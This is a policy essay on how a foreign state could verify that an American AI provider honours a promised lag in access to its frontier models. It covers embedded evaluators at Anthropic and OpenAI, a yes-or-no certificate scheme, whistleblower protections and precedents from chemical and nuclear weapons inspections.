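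A recipient has some ways to put pressure on the United States. Brookings notes that American AI depends on European, Japanese and South Korean suppliers for chipmaking machines, memory and materials, although it advises these countries against using that dependence as a threat. But recipients also depend on American chips. Japan's Noetra project, which is building AI models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which would expose it to American jurisdiction. A recipient that wanted to punish a broken promise by resuming frontier development might need chips whose export the United States controls.

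Interruptions like those of 2026 also make it harder to persuade other countries to accept a promised lag, which is meant to make building their own models unnecessary. RUSI expects the American restrictions to encourage other countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, and notes that a British industrial coalition including BAE Systems has announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

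Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute could become an "honest broker" in technical AI safety, since neither AI superpower created it. It has the skills to verify a promised lag for a third country. A provider might trust it less if Britain were also a recipient, and it could not do the job if Washington could cut off its access whenever a dispute arose.

Britain is now asking for more than pre-release tests. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that developers should be transparent about what they know and that independent experts should be able to check them, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham plans to pursue this through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. An expert inside a company could see models that the company never sends out for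 testing, but the US government could still restrict what a foreign expert sees at an American company.

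## Independent evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, work inside their companies. Anthropic gives one team access similar to that of its own staff, while OpenAI's assessors have narrower access. These evaluators are the closest existing thing to a verifier, a third party that both provider and recipient trust to check declarations without passing on secrets.

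Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the safety reason for evaluators to work inside AI companies. Outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, but some of the most severe risks may arise long before then, during internal deployment. Testing shortly before release is also too late to check whether a provider is keeping to a promised lag.

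### METR at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). He called this the key step in verifying "pacing commitments", meaning promises to slow AI development. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. The METR team has six members, who can use internal tools and systems about as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

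METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) shows how much a company may want to redact. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The work began two months before the October announcement, so later reports may have different terms.

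Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment in which METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, they estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a recipient whose access lags by three months is missing almost six months of progress at the old pace. The assessment also shows that outsiders can study a company's internal scores over time and publish a conclusion without releasing the scores.

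Others then have to take the conclusion on trust. In November the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December (White, 2026). He declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A recipient of promised access could expect the same answer unless its agreement said otherwise.

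### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their inner workings. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays.

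OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff approved individually by OpenAI can use a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only. They can request more access, and Transluce will publicly report which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its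 complete findings.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying models during training, evaluation and internal deployment. That could be long enough for the team to see a model enter internal use and record the date, if the model is within the team's scope.

### Which models they see and what they can publish

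An earlier exercise came closer to what a recipient needs. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their "most capable internal model(s) at the time of assessment" for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, and the companies approved what METR could disclose.

| Arrangement | Internal models the evaluator sees | What it can publish about them |
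|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company exercise | The most capable at the time | What each company approves |
| METR at Anthropic | Those it can reach with roughly a risk assessor's access | Conclusions, subject to redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Those within the agreed scope | Findings, subject to redactions, and the limits of its access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | At least one | No results |

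None of these terms guarantees that the evaluator sees every internal model. Even the four-company exercise presumably relied on each company to identify its best model, which could change during the assessment. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, eight days in, so Anthropic could honestly have named a weaker model on the 23rd than on the 24th. Employee-like access is better than a chosen sample because the evaluator can look beyond what the company selected. But employees don't see every project, and a company can restrict a new model to a small team.

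The terms also don't give any evaluator a clear right to announce that an unreleased model exists or when its use began, because the companies can redact non-public information, which includes both facts. METR has its own secrecy rules, published in February (METR 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know a non-public model's capabilities, which company made it and when METR is evaluating it, and they refer to it by codename. These rules make it safer for companies to give METR access, but METR would need an exception before it could tell a recipient anything about such a model.

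When Transluce mentioned an internal-only model on 13 November, it still revealed that OpenAI had one or would have one by early December. If OpenAI's staff were already using it that day, a 90-day promise would have required OpenAI to offer access to an equally good model by 11 February 2027 at the latest. But the internal model could be an experimental version weaker than the public GPT-6 Astra, and Transluce cannot publish the results that would show whether it is.

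METR has also published a dated judgement about internal models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July, based partly on a private version of the company's report. A recipient could use a similar statement about access but would need it sooner. The review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covers, and a 90-day deadline for any model in use on 15 July would have passed by 13 October.

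### How a yes-or-no certificate could work

No one involved in these arrangements has proposed using them to check a promised lag. The design below is an extrapolation from what evaluators already do.

1. The provider gives the verifier a list of every model its staff use for real work, with the date on which each snapshot entered use.
2. The verifier checks the list against company records. It tests each stronger snapshot soon after staff start using it, and stores the scores inside the company.
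3. On the certificate date, the verifier takes the best score among snapshots that entered use at least L months earlier. It then runs the same tasks on the recipient's current model, with the same computing budget.
4. The verifier tells the recipient "yes" if its model is at least as good, and "no" if it isn't.

The early test in step 2 is necessary because, by the certificate date, the provider may have replaced the model that was its best L months earlier. With a 90-day lag and a recipient that had Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026, the answer would have changed from yes on 24 May to no on 25 May if Anthropic's staff had used nothing better before Mythos Preview.

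The verifier should test the recipient's model without warning, through one of the recipient's ordinary accounts. Otherwise the provider could supply a better version for the day of the test. Testing this way would reveal some of the tasks to the provider, so the verifier would need a stock of fresh ones.

The parties also have to decide how to treat chance. Suppose both models attempt 400 tasks. The internal model solves 248 of them (62%) and the recipient's model solves 232 (58%). There are 60 tasks that only the internal model solves and 44 that only the recipient's model solves. The gap is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of

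√(60 + 44 − 16²/400) / 400 ≈ 2.5 percentage points

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 9. If the provider fails only when the recipient's model is clearly worse, the answer is yes, because the interval includes zero. If the provider has to show that the recipient's model is at most 5 points worse, the answer is no, because the gap could be as large as 9. Reducing the uncertainty from 5 points either way to 2 would take about 2,500 tasks.

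A certificate would reveal very little about a provider that keeps its promise. A rival that saw a "yes" would learn that the provider's best model of L months ago was probably no better than the one the recipient has now. A "no" would reveal that a stronger model has been in use for more than L months, but by then the provider should already have given the recipient something equally good. With monthly certificates, a recipient might not learn of a missed deadline for up to a month, which seems acceptable for a 90-day lag but poor for a 30-day one.

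Such bare statements have precedents. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists yes-or-no attestations as the least revealing way for a company to share its internal test results. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. There the company vouched for its results to the evaluator, whereas a certificate would have the evaluator vouch for the company to a foreign state. METR did something closer to this in 2025, when it read unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and told the public that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked.

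### How much access the verifier needs

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues define three levels of access for testing dangerous capabilities:

- AL1 is black-box access, in which evaluators send the model requests and read its outputs, with minimal information about it.
- AL2 is grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the model's internals, the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data, and substantial information.
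- AL3 is white-box access to the model's full internal workings, with comprehensive information.

A lag verifier could probably manage with black-box access to the models, because it only has to compare how well two models do the same tasks. In this scheme, black-box access can include earlier snapshots, versions trained without refusals and the ability to turn off safety filters, all of which would help because a refusal could otherwise look like a lack of ability. The verifier would also need the settings that control how the models run, which belong to AL2, so that it could give both models equal computing time.

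Grey-box access could make the comparison more precise. It shows evaluators the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, so they need fewer trials to estimate its performance. But these probabilities can reveal the model's size and design, so using more tasks would be the safer way to gain precision.

The most important information for verifying a promised lag is a list of the company's models and the date each entered use, which none of the three levels covers. The levels deal with training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures, all of which concern a model the evaluator already knows about. A lag verifier would also need enough access to staff and computing records to check the list, but could do without training data and most details of the safeguards.

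Time could limit evaluators more than access does. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations, though some outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. A verifier that started on the first day of internal use and took 20 business days would finish about two months before the end of a 90-day lag, but only about two days before the end of a 30-day lag.

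*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI paper by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), is based on work with 39 experts. It matches six types of access, from simple queries to computing infrastructure, against seven security risks, including model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that persists after the work is over. A verifier that never handles model weights should add little risk of model theft. Its access to company-wide records is more worrying, because a leak could expose every secret project at once. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. A verifier checking a promised lag could therefore read model names and dates on the company's own machines and take no copies away.

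Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but considers both incidents near-misses. A verifier that kept several providers' model lists on its own servers would attract attackers more capable than these.

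Technical tools could reduce the trust required. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, could run the verifier's tasks on the provider's model without showing either side the other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, but it would cover only the models the provider entered into the calculation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

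### What could defeat the certificate

If a provider leaves its best model off the list, the verifier will compare the recipient's model with the wrong one and unknowingly issue a false "yes". Interviews and computing records would make hiding a model riskier for the provider. METR used both at Anthropic, though to study the speed of research, not to search for hidden models. Records are better at revealing a large training run than a few people's later use of the finished model. If a company had 500,000 AI chips and its records accounted for 98% of them, the remaining 10,000 could be plenty to run a model for a small research team.

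The researcher Ajeya Cotra warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone can clearly confirm or refute. A promised lag has less of this problem, because whether staff used a particular model on 24 February is a question of fact, and comparing two models on agreed tasks is much easier than judging whether either might escape human control.

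The comparison can still go wrong if the verifier fails to get the best performance out of the internal model. Evaluators call getting a model's best performance elicitation, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn that it is often shallow when time is short. In the 400-task example, the internal model's 62% might depend on software tools that the provider had built for it. If it scored only 55% with the verifier's tools, the recipient's model would appear better at 58%, and the certificate would wrongly be a "yes". The provider would have no reason to correct the error. The verifier should therefore have the right to use the provider's tools and see its internal scores. The provider could also have to attest that it knows of no better result, with a penalty if that proves false.

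The verifier also depends on the provider for access. Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, lacks independence and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Money seems a smaller problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of its models, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, according to its *Updates* page. But an organisation whose work requires access may hesitate to issue a "no" if it could lose that access as a result.

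An agreement could reduce this dependence by fixing the verifier's term in advance and requiring the recipient's consent to any replacement. It could also treat a missing certificate as a "no". A provider would then gain nothing by shutting the verifier out, and the recipient could prove the breach to other governments, since anyone can see whether a certificate arrived on time.

Treating a missing certificate as a breach would also help if the provider's home state ordered secrecy. An order like the US export directive of June 2026, which covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, would shut out a verifier's foreign staff and anyone the recipient had nominated to the team. The government might also forbid the remaining staff to report what they found. The certificates would then stop, and the recipient would at least know that it could no longer rely on the promise.

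The provider's government might refuse to let its own security orders count as breaches. One compromise would be to allow it one missed certificate a year, as long as the skipped comparison is done later. This rule would not protect the recipient if the government forced the verifier to issue a false "yes". A verifier based in a third country would be harder to force, but the government would also be less willing to let it in.

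## Whistleblowers as a check on undeclared models

If a provider gives a verifier a false list of models, its own staff could expose it. An engineer who has used a model since July knows that a declared start date in November is wrong. California and the European Union protect employees who report some kinds of wrongdoing, and Congress is considering a similar law. But lawmakers designed these protections for safety and legal compliance, not for promises to foreign states.

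### What staff know

A provider could leave a model off its list, report a start date that is too late, or describe a strong model as a research experiment that does no real work. Hundreds of employees would know if the date were false for a coding agent that the whole company uses, but perhaps only twenty would know for a model that one small team uses. The research label is harder for staff to judge because they would need to know how the agreement defines real work, but anyone who had seen the model write code for a commercial product would have good evidence that the label was false.

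Redwood Research guesses that a technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway from that of a well-connected outside researcher to that of the company's chief executive. It estimates that the inside information useful for AI safety is worth about as much as knowing now what outsiders will know in 2.5 months. This estimate is one researcher's guess, though company staff the researcher asked gave a similar median. Redwood thinks staff currently get new models only slightly earlier than outsiders, so a model that stayed internal for five months would be unusual, and the people using it would probably notice.

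Companies also keep secrets from their own staff, which reduces the number of possible informants. Suppose each person who knows about a false declaration has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If n people know, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is over 99% for 500 people but only 18% for 20. The real chances are probably lower in both cases. Colleagues share the same fears, so their decisions aren't independent, and a company would choose a small secret team partly for its discretion.

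An informant also has to know what the company declared. If declarations are confidential, only the few people who write them might be able to check whether they are accurate. An agreement could easily fix this by requiring the provider to show employees the entries for the models they use. This would not expose one team's secrets to another, and a team whose model had no entry would know that something was wrong.

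Some news gets out informally. Redwood reports that some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and that researchers occasionally pass on what seem to be important secrets. A recipient with good contacts might hear about a hidden model this way, but it could not use a rumour to prove a breach to other governments. Redwood also warns that gossip might become scarce if AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically.

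### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The law offered him little protection, and OpenAI backed down only after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

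California has since banned some of these agreements. SB 53, as published on FindLaw, bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from telling the authorities about catastrophic dangers or violations of the Act. Employees elsewhere still face pressure. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so employees often depend on sales the company organises. Sayidali and colleagues also cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know that.

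Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said her objections were not the reason, and outsiders have no good way to check.

### What California law would do for an engineer

Suppose the promised lag is three months, and a provider's staff start using a model on 1 July. The recipient should have something equally good by 1 October. On 1 December, an engineer in San Francisco learns that the provider has declared a start date of 1 November. Under the declared date, the recipient will wait until 1 February, seven months after staff first used the model.

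SB 53 protects staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping control. Giving a foreign government access four months late falls far short of these requirements.

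The engineer could argue instead that the company broke the law by lying. As LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, any employee in California can report a suspected legal violation to a government agency, with only reasonable cause to believe it happened. SB 53's own ban on false statements often would not cover a wrong start date, so fraud is a more promising argument. If the recipient was paying for timely access, and the company lied to keep the payments coming, the engineer might reasonably suspect a crime. If the company merely delivered late, that would probably be a breach of contract, which the general whistleblower protections do not cover.

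Even a protected report would go to American officials, who would have no duty to tell the recipient of the AI access. California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though the engineer could also sue for damages. Contractors would not have these protections. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, early drafts of SB 53 covered them, but the final law leaves out many roles.

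The engineer could also use the company's internal reporting channel. SB 53 requires large developers to let safety staff report anonymously, send them monthly updates on their reports, and brief the board every quarter. The channel only has to cover catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53, so a company could decline to investigate a complaint about a foreign contract unless its own policy covered it. LawAI also warns that companies can probably work out who sent an anonymous report.

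An internal report might still be a sensible first step if the wrong date could be an honest mistake, such as counting from the day the whole company got the model instead of the day a small team did. But if managers chose the wrong date deliberately, reporting it internally would give them time to alter the records.

### The European channel and the American bill

The EU's AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use it to report anonymously, send documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Contractors and shareholders are eligible (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Legal protection against retaliation has covered reports of AI Act violations since 2 August 2026 (Law Society of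 Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*).

The engineer's report would fit best if the company had given the AI Office the same false date, or had not reported the model when it should have. Otherwise the office could still look at the report, because it can assess concerns that are not violations of the law, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. But an engineer on an American contract would probably have to rely on anonymity more than on European employment protection. AIWI says American staff may qualify for protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, but must report to it separately.

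The channel may also be too slow. The legal journal eucrim reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. If the engineer reported on 1 December, feedback in an ordinary case could arrive as late as 1 March, a month after the provider supplied the model on its false timetable.

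In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee on 15 May, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action after that. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually has to pass. A draft of the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections, but none of these proposals is law yet.

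The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect employees and contractors who report an AI-related violation of federal law, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. This is much broader than California's threshold of 50 casualties. If the false declaration amounted to federal fraud, the bill would cover the engineer's report. Otherwise, the engineer might argue that cheating a state that had given up frontier AI endangers national security, because that state might start building again. That argument is plausible, but it would be risky to rely on it in a lawsuit.

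Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, criticise the bill's phrase about responding appropriately because an informant would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. They also note that the bill does not cover violations of state law.

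Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, but would first have to complain to the Labor Department and might wait 180 days before going to court. The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people with authority inside the company. It mentions foreign entities only as parties that might acquire American AI through theft or other means.

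Securities law offers another route. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that AI employees can sometimes get protection if a company that is publicly traded or registered with the SEC breaks securities law. If the provider had told investors that it was honouring a valuable access agreement, the false date might have misled shareholders, and the engineer might earn a reward. But the SEC would act for the shareholders, and the recipient might hear nothing until a case became public.

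### Telling the recipient directly

The engineer could tell the recipient's embassy, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect this. American trade-secret law gives immunity to people who report suspected violations in confidence to a lawyer or to federal, state or local officials. The immunity does not cover reports to foreign officials. Under the Economic Espionage Act, anyone who passes on a trade secret without authority, knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, faces up to 15 years in prison. Whether a start date counts as a trade secret is arguable, but a company could say that its competitors would pay to know it.

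Export controls are less likely to cover a name and a date than they are to cover technical documents, but the engineer might need to attach such documents to be believed. Better proof would therefore carry more legal risk. If the model had been in classified government tests, the engineer could also face prosecution under secrecy laws.

An engineer who went to a newspaper would inform the recipient without contacting a foreign government. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill explicitly protects public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues would protect it if other reporting had failed or would be futile, or if a serious danger was imminent. A missed deadline might qualify if officials had ignored the engineer's report.

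### What an access agreement would have to add

The simplest addition would be a law in the provider's country that made a knowingly false declaration an offence. In the United States, California's general whistleblower statute would then protect an employee who reported such a declaration, as would the federal bill if Congress passed it. The agreement would not have to define a new kind of danger.

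Whistleblowers would still need a named body outside the provider's control to receive their reports. The verifier is the obvious choice because it already holds the declarations and can check a date against company records. In the example, it could confirm the July start date and change its next certificate from "yes" to "no". The certificate's recipient would learn that the provider had broken its promise, but not the engineer's name or anything about how the model works.

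Anyone reporting to this body would need immunity from trade-secret, export-control and contract claims under the law of the provider's country. The immunity could cover only the disclosure of a model's name, dates of use, users and test scores. The body would also need staff with security clearance to handle reports about models in classified tests.

Protection should extend to outside evaluators. Gitau and colleagues point out that the federal bill might not protect a researcher who tests a model under an unpaid partnership from the AI company, because the company doesn't employ them. They propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement. More people may soon be in a similar position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors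 by 31 December.

Gitau and colleagues also suggest presuming retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, and protecting employees' equity and visas. Another proposal copies an SEC rule that bans companies from imposing silencing agreements, even ones they never enforce. One case under that rule in the 2024 fiscal year ended in an $18 million penalty. A similar ban would help an engineer who is still deciding whether to speak, while most of the other protections help only afterwards.

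Rewards could make up for some of the risk. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* says tips led to about 70% of the civil fraud money the United States recovered from 1987 to 2023, nearly $53 billion. The firm represents whistleblowers, and the figure doesn't show how many would have come forward without a reward, but it suggests that insiders find fraud that officials miss. One researcher had nearly $2 million at stake in 2024, so a token payment would not persuade many people. A tenth of a $50 million penalty for a false declaration would be $5 million. The reward should come from the provider's penalty, since a payment from the recipient would look like a bribe for spying.

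### False reports, spying and tighter secrecy

Some reports will be wrong. Suppose 5% of declarations are false, and that employees report half of the false ones and 2% of the true ones, perhaps because they mistake a restricted test for real work. Then only about 57% of the reported declarations are false. A report should therefore lead to a check of the records before any penalty. The check will probably be fairly quick if the dispute is about a date, but slower if the company admits using the model and says the work was only research.

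A provider may also fear that a foreign state will recruit its staff and use the reporting channel as cover. A separate body reduces this risk, because the engineer never has to meet the recipient's officials and direct contact with them can remain illegal. Some risk remains because the body's files would name people willing to disclose company secrets, and a foreign intelligence service would want those names. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes a similar trade-off with trade secrets in domestic law, and the trade-off is harder to settle when the beneficiary is another state.

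The most serious objection is that providers would respond by telling fewer people about their best models. That could make the models less safe, since fewer employees could notice dangerous behaviour. It would also make the models less valuable to the provider, because only twenty people might use a model that thousands could have used. Whistleblowers may therefore limit how widely a provider can use a hidden model even if they never expose it. This limit will matter less as AI agents do more of the research, since a team of twenty could then get much more out of a hidden model.

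## Treaty declarations and inspections for internal models

An engineer's report about a hidden model does little good unless somebody has the right to check it. Arms-control treaties give inspectors that right and require states to declare facts outsiders could not otherwise learn. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent for checking a promised lag, because its inspectors visit private companies as well as military sites and its rules protect secrets unrelated to weapons.

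### Declarations and inspections of chemical weapons

The convention has been in force since 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out its inspections. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* requires a state to make an initial declaration when it joins and further declarations every year. These cover its weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian plants that handle chemicals with possible military uses.

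Inspectors then compare the declarations with what they find on site. By the end of August 2025 they had carried out 3,518 chemical weapons inspections and 4,891 industry inspections, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. The American Chemical Society describes routine inspections as cooperative and says the team checks declarations and does not investigate. A routine inspector at an AI company would likewise test the models on the provider's list without looking for others.

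Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects a breach can request a challenge inspection of any site in any other member state (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*). The inspected state has no veto. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority, and neither state takes part in the decision. If the request was abusive, the council considers whether the requesting state should bear some of the cost.

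The timetable is in Part X of the treaty's annex on verification, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and must let it into the site within 108 hours of its arrival. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the state agrees to extend it, and a draft final report follows within 20 days. If a team arrived at the shortest notice and every later step took as long as the rules allow, about four weeks would pass between the notice and the draft report. That delay is acceptable for a 90-day lag but would use up almost all of a 30-day one.

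The inspected state may also have five days between the notice and the inspectors' entry. This delay matters less for chemical weapons, because inspectors can test wipes and soil for traces and watch the vehicles leaving the site. A company could delete a model's files or send them elsewhere much faster. A challenge inspection of an AI company would therefore depend on records the company submitted before it knew inspectors were coming.

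During the visit, the state can use "managed access" to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and have the inspectors pick a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. It can also restrict sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, which limits what inspectors learn much as a yes-or-no certificate would. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that what it hides is unrelated to the suspected breach.

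An AI company could shield its source code, training data and research plans from inspectors in the same way. But it could not log off all its computers, because the inspectors would need the logs that show which models staff used and when.

By October 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection under it. States have preferred ad hoc missions, such as those in Syria, Malaysia and the United Kingdom, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The update also says that 51 of the 193 members had not yet told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018 instead of carrying out air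 strikes.

One likely reason for this reluctance is that a request amounts to a public accusation, and a state that makes one and finds nothing may be embarrassed or face a request in return. A recipient that depends on the provider for its AI would have even more reason to hesitate. An access agreement should therefore include random visits that don't require an accusation.

### What inspectors missed in Syria and Iraq

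Syria joined the convention in 2013, and an international mission removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tons of the chemical agents Syria had declared. In January 2016 the OPCW confirmed that all the declared weapons had been destroyed. But it could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and it found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons after the country joined.

The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors search more widely. OPCW (2026) reports that Syria may have been obliged to declare at least two of the sites inspectors visited in 2025. In March 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 other sites may have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons program (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, in the first such effort since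 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026).

The OPCW checked the declared weapons thoroughly, but it took more than 11 years and a change of government to uncover some of the omissions from the declaration. An AI model that a provider left off its list would be obsolete long before 11 years had passed.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a similar experience in Iraq. It regularly inspected the nuclear material Iraq declared, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared material and interview a site's operators. The agency also uses intelligence from its members, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) recount in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.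 Such intelligence led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea, which it suspected of producing undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused, and in 1993 announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A lag verifier would likewise have to test the listed models and search for unlisted ones, and the provider could still refuse to let the verifier in.

### Two proposals for AI inspections

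Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of superintelligent AI. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, well below today's frontier. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing.

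The draft also requires states to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which together cost about $500,000) in a declared facility. States must update a register of these chips at least every 90 days, with serial numbers where available. Inspectors can use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and the operator's declarations of what the chips are doing, which they can check by rerunning some of the declared work.

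In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of national regulation. Companies would notify their governments before frontier training runs, and the largest data centres would give auditors anonymised reports on how customers use them. Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that answers too late may be busy with an undeclared run. States that did not meet the agency's standards could not import the most advanced chips.

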